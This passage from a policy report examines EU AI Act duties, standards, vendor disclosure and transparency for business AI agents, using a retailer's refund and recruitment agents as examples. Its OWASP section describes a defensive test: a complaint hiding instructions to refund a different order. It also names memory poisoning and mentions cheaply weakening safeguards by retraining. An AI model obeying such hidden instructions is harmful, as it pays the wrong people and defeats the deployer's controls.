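Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential until the enquiry, and DIN charges from 173.40 euros for the risk management draft. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A rejected applicant has an interest in how the standard on bias defines unfair treatment, but is unlikely to have a seat on a national standards committee.

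None of the drafts uses "agent" as a legal category, but Nannini and colleagues still expect them to cover agents. The risk management draft, for example, requires a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when identifying its risks. Nannini and colleagues are less confident about the cybersecurity standard, because researchers published the main classifications of attacks on agents after its drafting cycle, and the working documents did not yet reflect them. They also quote a prediction from a report by The Future Society that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The report predates the versions that went out for comment in May.

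### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

In 2026, a vendor is more likely to offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than proof that it follows EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 has existed since 2023. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the Act's quality management standard because its goals and definitions don't match what the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new one.

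Much of the mismatch concerns whose risk counts. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and companies generally assess that effect against their own objectives. Suppose the ranking agent wrongly puts a good applicant last. She loses her chance of the job, but if the rest of the shortlist is strong, the retailer loses almost nothing. It could therefore rate the risk as low, accept it, document the decision and pass an audit. The European draft standard on risk management starts from risks to people like her. StandICT.eu's summary of the draft, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, describes a process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

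ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on impact assessment, and a conscientious company will use them to consider the people its system affects. But because the standard covers management systems, the auditor checks only that the company carries out the assessments, not how the agent behaves.

The retailer would learn from the certificate that the vendor has an AI policy, assigned responsibilities and a procedure for managing data. This is useful because a vendor with no such procedures probably can't answer questions about a failed refund. The retailer should also check the certificate's scope, since it may cover only part of the vendor's business. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has chosen to apply.

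In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a vendor's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The report is not a certificate, although sales staff often call it one. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning that a system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually of several months. The retailer could learn from a Type 2 report that the vendor promptly closes the accounts of staff who leave. But if the refund agent sends 39 euros to the wrong customer through a connection it is authorised to use, no access control has failed. The optional section on processing integrity comes closest to the retailer's concern, but the retailer would still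 have to check whether the accountant tested the agent's decisions or only the software that carries them out.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives an example of what a product test can add. It assesses the risk of leaking personal information using published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The testers placed email addresses in the text given to GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and measured how often it revealed them. The rate was 0% with no example of a disclosure in the prompt, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The Eticas method converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst result, here 5, which gives an E, the lowest grade. An average would have hidden that the model's protection held only when the prompt contained no example.

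The example is old and tests a model without tools, so it doesn't show how a current agent would perform. The thresholds also depend on judgement. Eticas gives the highest severity to a disclosure rate of 60% or more when the information came from the user's own input. The threshold drops to 30% when the model reproduces the information from training data, because nobody knows about the exposure in that case. The paper acknowledges that both thresholds are a first attempt. A retailer with strict privacy obligations might reasonably consider a single leak unacceptable. Still, the retailer can dispute a measured rate and a stated threshold, which it can't do with a certificate that contains neither.

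### The American track

Companies in the United States, and many elsewhere, organise their work on AI risk around the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 and extended with a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) observes that many organisations treat it as the main guide for their AI governance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that its many subcategories describe activities, not risks. The framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so a vendor can say it "follows NIST" without an auditor having checked the claim. That statement therefore proves less than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

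In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led technical standards and open protocols. Pillsbury expected the initiative to cover security controls, agent identity and permissions, interoperability between vendors, and testing. The testing work could matter most to the retailer, since it might produce ways to assess agents' performance.

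The first documents were mostly questions. The center asked for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March, and planned listening sessions in April with people from finance, health care and education. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. These documents show what NIST considers difficult, but they don't give vendors a standard to comply with.

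NIST's agenda also includes control overlays and an interoperability profile, which would be more concrete. A control overlay selects measures from NIST's catalogue of security controls and adapts them to one type of system. NIST has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The interoperability profile would set out how agents and tools from different makers should work together. It is unclear how much of either NIST had completed by December 2026. A retailer whose vendor claims to follow them should ask for the document's title, version and date, and ask whether it was a draft.

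Even finished NIST documents would not bind the retailer. They could still affect it through contracts, since NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect, according to Pillsbury. An overlay also would not show whether the agent makes good decisions. A refund agent can have tightly limited permissions and a verified identity and still misread the returns policy.

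### Frameworks written for agents

Other organisations have moved faster than the formal standards bodies. Four of their frameworks deal specifically with agents.

| Framework | Who wrote it | What it covers | Certificate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Limits on an agent's powers, human accountability, technical controls, responsibilities of users | No |
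| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up | Controls on privacy, security, safety, reliability and accountability | Yes |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security | Ten security risks, including misuse of tools | No |
| Agentic Profile | The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | An extension of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to agents | No |

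Singapore's framework, released in January 2026, is government guidance and involves no testing. It advises setting limits before deployment, as the retailer did when it capped refunds at 200 euros. A company could use the framework as a checklist, but no outside party would confirm that the company had followed it.

The OWASP list is more useful to someone who tests agents, because it describes what to try. Its entries include tool misuse, memory poisoning and unsafe code execution. For the refund agent, a tester might write a complaint with hidden instructions to refund a different order, then check whether the payment goes through. The retailer could ask its vendor for results on each of the ten risks. But the list covers only security, so an agent could do well on all ten and still reject valid claims.

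The Cloud Security Alliance's profile will suit a company that already uses NIST's framework and wants to extend it to agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues group both this profile and the OWASP list with reference works. They group AIUC-1 with the laws and the standards that an auditor can assess conformity against.

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that leads to a certificate, which a company gets after an audit and technical tests of its agent. One of its controls requires the company to prevent leaks of personal information. AIUC-1 is closer to what the retailer wants than ISO/IEC 42001, because it requires tests of the agent itself. The start-up behind the standard also arranges insurance for agents. Insurers pay for failures, so the start-up has a reason to care whether certified agents fail. But it also has a commercial reason to want many companies certified.

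There is little independent evidence for any of the four. To show that an AIUC-1 certificate indicates a more reliable agent, a researcher would have to compare how often certified and uncertified agents fail at similar work, and no such study seems to exist. For the other three, a researcher would have to show that companies that follow the guidance have fewer incidents. A retailer that relies on any of the four is trusting the judgement of the experts who wrote it. That judgement may be good, but the retailer should still test the agent on its own cases.

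Galdon Clavell and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of these frameworks with older ones, matching 18 frameworks against eight categories of risk. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more frameworks. For agents, the AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's generative AI profile had none. AIUC-1, the OWASP list and the Cloud Security Alliance profile all matched closely. The researchers conclude that an audit of an agent against the Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be partial, and that the auditor should also use at least one framework written for agents.

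They attribute this to timing. Governments and standards committees take years to agree on a text, whereas they estimate that agents spread as a product in roughly eighteen months. They write that every binding framework was final before or as agents emerged, and that only frameworks written for agents and IBM's AI Risk Atlas, all from 2025 or later, have direct coverage. But their table shows another close match in AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from government rules and company policies. If that entry is right, some rules or policies already dealt with agent risks before 2025.

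The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the mapping favours texts that specifically address agents over general duties that also cover them. The scores that Darapaneni and colleagues gave to six legal regimes favour such texts too.

Eticas, where all three writers work, sells AI audits, so it benefits commercially from concluding that existing audits need supplementing. Its own auditors made the matches by hand. The company has published its main categories of risk but keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private, so an outsider can check few of the steps from a named risk to a grade. It has demonstrated the whole process only for privacy and bias, not for agents. Even so, the conclusion may well be right. Gardhouse and Oueslati, who do not sell audits, reached a similar view of the AI Act from its text.

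### Whether to wait for better tests

Some of the delay in Europe has a technical cause. A standard normally describes a test that two laboratories can run with the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult for AI because the same model can give different answers to the same input, and fixing its random settings in a laboratory often fails to reproduce real use. Models may score well on benchmarks through superficial pattern matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Companies also update their models often, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

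Agents are harder to test because a tester has to simulate the systems around them. A test of the refund agent would need an order database, a payment system that sometimes returns errors, and customers who leave out important facts. Two laboratories that built these differently could get different results for the same agent.

This is a good argument for patience, and the presumption of conformity strengthens it. Buyers can ignore a poor test in a voluntary checklist, but a poor test in a cited standard gives every vendor that passes it a legal advantage, and an authority that suspects a problem has to prove it. Vendors would also have little reason to pay for a better test when the poor one already gives them the presumption. Attacks on agents change quickly, so a fixed list of attacks in a cybersecurity standard could be out of date within a year after the standard is cited.

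Waiting also harms people, mostly buyers and the public. Suppose three vendors each advertise a refund agent that is "97% accurate". One measured this on simple cases, another excluded every case that the agent handed to a clerk, and the third counted a refund as correct if the customer didn't complain. A retailer can't compare these figures. At 20,000 cases a month, an agent with a true error rate of 6% makes 600 more errors than one with a rate of 3%. Bisconti and Galisai write that without a common method, every provider has to invent its own proof, and every assessor has to judge evidence unlike any other provider's.

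They propose a way to start before the science is settled. A standard would require the measured properties to stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, but it would not require identical outputs. For the refund agent, a laboratory might run the same 1,000 cases ten times, with small changes in wording, and report the average error rate and the spread. If the rate of wrong refusals ranged from 2% to 3%, the retailer would know roughly what to expect, but if it ranged from 1% to 9%, the average would be of little use. General standards would define such methods, and separate profiles for medicine, banking or recruitment would set the acceptable error rates.

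This division of labour seems right for agents too. The committees could agree fairly soon on how to describe test cases, count hand-overs to a person and report variation, and leave the pass marks until there is more experience. Bisconti and Galisai support their proposal with reasoning rather than laboratory trials, so it is not yet known whether independent testers would get similar results. Bisconti is also one of Nannini's co-authors, so the two papers do not independently support the view that standards are necessary and workable.

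### Overlapping standards without a common map

The number of documents is itself a problem. The international committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 had published 44 AI standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 classifications of AI risk. Many of these documents cover the same subjects in different words, so a company that has gathered evidence for one needs to know how much of it can be reused for another.

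There seems to be no official map, accepted by regulators, that connects the European standards, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's documents and the frameworks for agents. Existing maps cover only part of this. The Z annex connects a European standard with the AI Act, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a technical report on how the European standards relate to one another.

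Such a map is hard to draw because some documents list harms, others stages of development, and others principles. ISO/IEC 42001 lists activities, such as doing an impact assessment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't treat that activity as an exact match for the risk of discrimination, because a company can do an assessment and still discriminate.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that one mapping serves seven frameworks "at the conceptual level", and their mapping of personal data leaks shows the limits of this approach. The risk corresponds exactly to a control in AIUC-1 but to only part of Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which also covers other attacks on a system. A vendor that passed the AIUC-1 test for leaks would have evidence for that part of Article 15(5), but an authority would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

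The retailer will probably end up with certificates and reports that repeat one another. Its vendor might present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, all of which cover customer data protection in some way. The retailer would have to read all three to find out whether anyone had tested the agent for wrongly refusing refunds.

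## Dividing duties among suppliers and getting information from them

Certificates leave many questions about an agent unanswered, so the retailer has to ask its suppliers. The AI Act assigns duties by legal role, so what the suppliers must tell the retailer depends partly on each company's role. A company can change roles without noticing, for example by using a rented agent for a new purpose.

### Duties of the developer, the provider and the deployer

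According to Nannini and colleagues, Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law in training and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

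The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. Nannini and colleagues note that autonomy and tool use can determine whether the Commission designates a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

An agent provider's duties depend on the agent's risk class. For a high-risk agent, Article 16 adds formal steps to the technical requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the text in force since July 2026, lists a signed declaration of conformity and the CE marking among these steps. The provider must also correct faults and, when an authority asks, prove conformity. Under Article 13, it must give the deployer instructions for use that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is,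 where it is known to fail and how people should oversee it.

The deployer of a high-risk agent has to follow those instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The retailer would have to tell its workers' representatives before using a high-risk system on staff, and tell applicants when such a system is involved in decisions about them. It would also use the provider's Article 13 information in its data protection impact assessment, the study of risks to people that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data.

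The retailer could rank applicants without assessing the impact on fundamental rights, but the European Commission's *Article 27* would require an assessment if the retailer let the refund agent check customers' creditworthiness before offering instalments. The assessment covers the affected groups, the specific risks to them, how often the system will run and how people can complain. The deployer has to take the provider's information into account, so the assessment will be vague if the provider's instructions are.

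The model developer must inform the agent provider regardless of the agent's risk class, but the agent provider must give the deployer instructions under Article 13 only if the agent is high-risk. For the refund agent, the vendor therefore has a right to documentation about the model, but the retailer has no comparable right under the Act to documentation about the agent and has to negotiate for it.

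### When the retailer becomes a provider

The personnel department's plan to rank applicants could make the retailer a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, treats a company as a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

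| What the retailer does | Who is the provider of the ranking agent? |
| --- | --- |
| Rents a ready-made recruitment agent and uses it as instructed | The vendor |
| Puts its own name or trademark on that agent | The retailer |
| Adds an unplanned feature that affects compliance, such as scoring video interviews | The retailer |
| Sets up the general platform, which the vendor did not intend for hiring, to rank applicants | The retailer |

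The last row describes the department's actual plan. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog article from Data Protection Report, gives nearly the same example, an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. It adds that substantial modification is generally not possible with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function. Business agent platforms differ because customers are meant to configure them.

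Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently in cases of rebranding, but it has no such wording for substantial modification or a change of purpose. The vendor could agree to do the paperwork for the ranking agent, but an authority could still hold the retailer responsible for the provider's duties.

Once the retailer becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that specific system and must help the retailer. Under the July amendments, this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The retailer would need all of these, since it can't assess a ranking agent's conformity from a platform's settings page.

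The vendor does not have to provide this help if it has clearly said that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is fair to a vendor that never intended its system to be used for recruitment, but it also gives every vendor a reason to put the exclusion in its contract. A customer that ignores the exclusion takes on the full duties of a provider without the documents it needs to meet them.

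Another paragraph of Article 25 might still help the retailer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The exception for vendors that exclude high-risk uses appears only in the paragraph on helping a successor, so the retailer could argue that its vendor, as a supplier, must sign an agreement anyway. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a recruitment system. Commission guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain were in preparation in late 2025, according to a document published by the Council of the European Union. Until a court or authority settles the point, it is safer to buy an agent whose vendor sells it for recruitment and accepts the provider's role.

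A change of role can also change which authority supervises a company. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in July, the AI Office supervises an agent's provider if the same corporate group developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. A national authority would still supervise the retailer, because it is a deployer outside that group.

### Retraining the model

A company that retrains a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for this at one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional and limits the new provider's duties to the modification.

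Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The threshold would be a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. The retailer then retrains the model on a year's 240,000 refund cases, each about 1,000 word fragments long. Training takes six operations per parameter per fragment, by a common rule of thumb, so the retailer would use about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. It would have to do roughly 70,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

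Lawyers describe the threshold as less rigid than the FAQ suggests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, which is judged case by case and generally presumed above one third. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier version, calls the threshold an "indicative criterion" and notes that it applies only to downstream companies, not to the original developer. Nannini and colleagues add that the guidelines don't bind courts and that critics consider the threshold both too broad and too narrow. Both criticisms seem plausible, because a short retraining run can weaken a model's safeguards with almost no compute, while a very long one might change little that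 matters.

The threshold concerns only the model. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the step from deployer to provider, which could mislead readers into thinking that a company below it always remains a deployer. The retailer could become the provider of a ranking agent without training anything. Even a small amount of retraining could also be a substantial modification of a high-risk agent if it affected compliance, for instance by making the rankings less accurate for older applicants.

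### Who controls personal data when an agent chooses its steps

Data protection law instead assigns roles to a controller, which determines the purposes and means of using personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agent seems to complicate this because it chooses some of the steps itself. For example, the ranking agent could search for an applicant's social media profile without anyone at the retailer having chosen that step.

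*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidance that the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) issued in February 2026, treats the agent as one of the means that a controller selects. The retailer chose to use an agent for recruitment, so it remains the controller and must answer for the search. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* also reads the guidance to mean that technical autonomy changes neither the legal nature of the processing nor who is responsible for it. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by supervising its software less.

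The roles of the outside services that an agent contacts are harder to work out. The AEPD's method is to ask what the relationship would be if an employee contacted the same service. Applied to the refund agent, it gives roughly these results:

- A courier's website that supplies opening hours has no role in data protection law, provided that it can't link the query to a person.
- A translation service that receives a customer's message acts as a processor.
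- An insurer that receives a claim for a damaged parcel is probably a controller in its own right. The AEPD reaches that result for a clinic that sends treatment details to a patient's insurer.
- The vendor that runs the whole agent as a service is a processor, and the retailer must also look at the sub-processors behind it, which may include the model developer.

The AEPD expects the controller to document these data flows and identify each third party's role. The controller must also tell people about any additional recipients of their data. These duties are manageable for a program that always contacts the same four services, but an agent with open access to the web may contact a service that nobody at the retailer has heard of. The AEPD's remedy is to configure which services the agent can reach and review their terms before it uses them. An approved list makes the agent less flexible,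 but without one the retailer would have to document data flows after they happened.

A supplier may want to reuse customers' messages for its own purposes, such as retraining its model. The AEPD accepts that this can be lawful but expects the controller to keep control of that reuse. It also warns against letting an agent consent automatically, without any check, when a web form asks for consent to some further use of personal data.

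The guidance doesn't bind courts or other countries' authorities, but it rests on GDPR concepts that apply across the EU, so the retailer can reasonably use it outside Spain. For processing with a large impact on people, the AEPD also wants evidence beyond formal documents, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* highlights the regulator's warning about an "illusion of reliability", which arises when an agent looks consistent but nobody has properly understood its behaviour.

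### Evidence that deployers lack

Many deployers seem unable to produce evidence even about their own part. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion article published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Abhishek Sharma describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. In Sharma's experience, teams spend weeks debating whether they are a provider or a deployer and then stop.

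Sharma repeatedly finds the same five gaps in organisations. They lack a complete inventory of their AI systems. For example, managers may name three or four before someone in personnel mentions a screening tool on trial. They have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no approved note giving the reasons. To explain human oversight, they provide an organisation chart, which doesn't show who reviews the system's output or when that person must step in. They have a record-keeping policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system's logs. They also haven't agreed when to suspend a system that behaves strangely.

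Sharma attributes several of these gaps to the mistaken belief that compliance is the vendor's job. A vendor can supply instructions and test results, but only the retailer can show which clerk reviewed the rankings on a given day. Sharma recommends starting with the inventory, because the other records depend on it.

The article reports one practitioner's experience with organisations that had sought an assessment, and it does not give the number that had each gap. Sharma runs a company in this field and so has a financial interest in finding gaps. The article was also written before the high-risk duties were postponed. Even so, the gaps are plausible, and a company can check for them in an afternoon by asking for the five records.

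### What the makers of agents publish

If the retailer tried to compare vendors from public documents, it would find a lot about features and little about safety. The best evidence is the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 products: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms for business agents. A product qualified only if the public could use it without engineering skills and if many people searched for it or its developer was either prominent in the field or worth at least a billion dollars.

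The researchers recorded 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 entries. Seven of them divided the work by field, so that one person judged the same question for every product, and a second person checked each entry. They relied on public information and opened accounts to look at some of the products, but did not test how any agent behaved. Each company had four weeks to correct its entries; 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments.

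| Public information at the end of 2025 | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Safety-related fields with no information, all products | 135 of 240 |
| The same, business platforms | 69 of 104 |
| The same, browser agents | 24 of 40 |
| The same, chat applications | 42 of 96 |
| Products with a system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Products with no internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Products with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
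| Products with published capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's safety and how it was evaluated. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the four products with a system card for the agent itself. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 products with frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. Other developers published cards only for the underlying model, or none. The retailer can't learn much about its refund agent from a model card, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

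Public safety information varied widely between companies. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in one. The business platforms, which the retailer would choose from, did worst. Their vendors mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. The Index also found little public information on whether agents disclose that they are AI, and uneven information on the traces they leave and how users can stop them.

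An empty field shows only that the researchers found no public information. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where information was missing and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly and shared the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers read only English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in German or Japanese. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, one of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and an empty entry there may only mean that nobody has reported an incident.

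The Index establishes that an outsider could not check most safety claims about these products. A confidential test is not much more useful than no test to a customer whose refund the agent refuses, or to a researcher comparing vendors.

Staufer and colleagues go further and argue that developers publish more about capability than about safety, which they call a weaker form of "safety-washing". Their counts support this only partly. Nine products had capability benchmarks and at most five had internal safety results, so most vendors published neither. Many business vendors seem to publish few measurements of any kind, so a buyer would find few accuracy figures either.

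The University of Cambridge's announcement of February 2026 gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, whereas a version of the paper gives 227. An earlier index, for 2024, covered 67 agents under broader criteria, including some from academic groups. Only nine fields carried over unchanged, so comparing the two years' percentages doesn't measure progress. Vendors may also have published system cards or test results since the end of 2025, so a buyer in December 2026 should look for current documents before assuming that a field is still empty.

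### A platform and its customer

HubSpot's Breeze, one of three products that Staufer and colleagues examined in detail, shows why better public documents would solve only part of the problem. A customer builds an agent by filling in fields in a template, and the platform selects the model automatically. The customer can set which tools the agent may use and which employees may run it, but these settings don't limit what the agent writes.

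HubSpot lists compliance with SOC 2, names a protective layer around the model, and reports that the security company PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, an attempt to break into the system. Staufer and colleagues found no description of the test's method and no results. Even a full report would mainly have shown whether an intruder could get in, so a customer would still not know how often an agent built from the template picks the wrong customer record.

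Suppose a retailer used HubSpot's platform and wrote in the template that the agent should "refuse late claims", and the agent then refused a claim that was late only because the parcel was. HubSpot would know how the template turns the instruction into a prompt but not what the retailer's returns policy says about late parcels. The retailer would know the policy but could not inspect the model's behaviour. Each could truthfully say its own part worked as designed. To find the fault, somebody would have to bring together the instruction, the full prompt, the order record and the output, and neither company has to arrange that unless a law or their contract requires it.

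Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform like Breeze acts mainly on internal databases, which limits the harm it can do outside the company. They treat agent-specific guardrails as the customer's responsibility because the platform assigns them to the customer. This may suit a large company with its own testers, but a small company that chose a template because it has no engineers is unlikely to write good guardrails.

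### What to ask for in the contract

Article 25 requires a former provider to give certain kinds of help, and that list is a good starting point for any agent contract, even where the Act doesn't apply it. For the refund agent, the retailer could ask for a description of known failures, the results of tests on comparable refund cases, and a test environment for running its own tests. Such access is more useful than most documents because the retailer can put 500 of its past cases through the agent and count the wrong refusals without seeing the vendor's code.

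The retailer should also ask for advance notice when the vendor changes the model or the scaffolding, so that it can repeat its tests. The contract should secure access to action logs and prompt notice of incidents. For personal data, the AEPD expects the retailer to check the processor terms that the GDPR requires, how long suppliers keep the data, and any transfers outside the EU. The retailer should add a clear rule on whether anyone may train on its customers' messages. The AEPD suggests that companies could use an agent to track suppliers' changing terms, which might save time but would give the retailer another agent to check.

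Contracts are mostly confidential, so there is little public evidence of what suppliers refuse. The Index offers some hints: platforms for building agents generally made guardrails optional and explained little about built-in protections, and most companies did not engage with the researchers' request for corrections. A vendor will probably refuse to hand over its source code, its complete prompts and details of other customers' incidents. A model developer two steps up the supply chain may offer a mid-sized retailer only its standard terms.

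Small vendors face the same difficulty when customers pass duties on to them. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, asked legislators not to let companies use contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller providers. The association represents AI companies, but its point is sound. If a retailer makes a ten-person vendor promise that the underlying model is free of bias, neither of them learns anything about the model. The promise might affect who pays for harm, but only if the vendor can afford to pay.

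The Act leaves room for a more balanced arrangement by allowing the AI Office to publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The Office has no duty to publish them, and they would not be written for a deployer such as the retailer. They could still help as a reference, because a small customer finds it easier to ask for a clause that an official body has recommended.

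Some secrecy is justified. If a vendor published the exact wording that tricks its agent into paying a refund, criminals would use it before every customer had a corrected version. For the same reason, Staufer and colleagues included only weaknesses that were already public in their Index. Published test cases also lose value, because a developer can tune its agent to pass them. Incident reports may contain other customers' personal data. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, but its wording refers to the paragraph on helping a successor, not the one on written agreements with suppliers.

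These reasons justify withholding particular details but not refusing all disclosure. Knowing the error rate on ordinary refund cases would hardly help an attacker. The vendor can show more sensitive material to the retailer's testers under a confidentiality agreement, or have an independent tester report the method and results without revealing the attack itself.

A confidentiality agreement with the vendor can keep the retailer from explaining the ranking agent's decisions to applicants. The AEPD notes that the GDPR entitles an applicant to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision if it is fully automated and significantly affects her. The retailer has to provide this information, so before signing, it should make sure that the vendor will supply it and that the contract allows the retailer to pass it on to applicants and regulators.

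## Telling people and websites that an agent is acting

A customer can ask why an agent refused her refund only if she knows an agent was involved. Similarly, a parcel carrier that finds odd traffic on its website doesn't know whom to call. The retailer's agent chats with customers, sends email, enters other companies' websites and makes decisions that affect people it never contacts. EU law gives people who chat with the agent a clear right to know that they are dealing with one, but it gives the websites almost no such right.

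### Customers who chat with the agent

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The provider must design such a system so that people learn, by the start of the first exchange, that they are dealing with AI. This duty falls on the vendor, not the retailer, unless the retailer has become the provider.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines settle most questions about how to tell people in a chat window that they are dealing with AI. A prominent notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough. The guidelines do not accept a line in the terms and conditions, a general statement that the website uses AI, the word "assistant" alone, or a remark that the system runs on a language model.

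The refund agent may need to give more than one notice. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in complaints handling, financial advice and health advice. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever a customer asks or seems confused. If a customer writes "Are you the lady I spoke to yesterday?", the agent should say that it is an AI.

A provider can leave out the notice if the system is obviously an AI or if the law authorises the system to detect or investigate crime. The Commission limits the first exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers can qualify, but the Commission says helpdesk chatbots do not. A retailer without legal authority to investigate crime couldn't use the second exception to run an undisclosed agent that questions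 customers about refund fraud.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act places no disclosure duty on deployers. If a retailer bought an agent and then hid the vendor's notice that it is an AI, an authority would probably have to treat the retailer as a provider or turn to consumer law, which bans misleading omissions.

### People who receive its email or live with its decisions

Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) covers an agent if it can interact with the people instructing it or with anyone else while carrying out a task, for example by making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating contracts. According to the European Commission, agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction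 is reasonably likely.

The guidelines' duty to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which only requires that people learn they are interacting with AI. Because the guidelines don't bind courts, a vendor could argue that naming the person is good practice rather than a legal requirement. A retailer has little reason to resist, since its emails carry its name anyway. Whether the duty is binding matters more for an agent that negotiates for a used car on behalf of a private buyer.

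The guidelines also give an email with an AI label at the top as an example of a proper notice. Applied to the retailer, they lead to roughly these results:

| What the agent does | Who is at the other end | Notice under Article 50(1)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails a customer, who can reply | The customer | Yes |
| Emails a payment confirmation from an address that takes no replies | The customer | Unclear |
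| Drafts an email that a clerk reviews and sends | The customer | No |
| Refuses a refund, which a clerk then explains by phone | The customer | No |
| Queries the carrier's tracking database | Software | No |
| Fills in the free-text box of the carrier's claims form | Probably an employee of the carrier | Probably |
| Chats with the carrier's support bot | Software, until an employee takes over | Unclear |

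The payment confirmation may or may not count as an interaction, which the Commission defines as a two-way exchange. Nobody can reply to the confirmation, so it seems to fall outside that definition, but it may also be the last step of a conversation that began in the chat window. The vendor can label it with one line of text, so there is little point in disputing whether the label is required.

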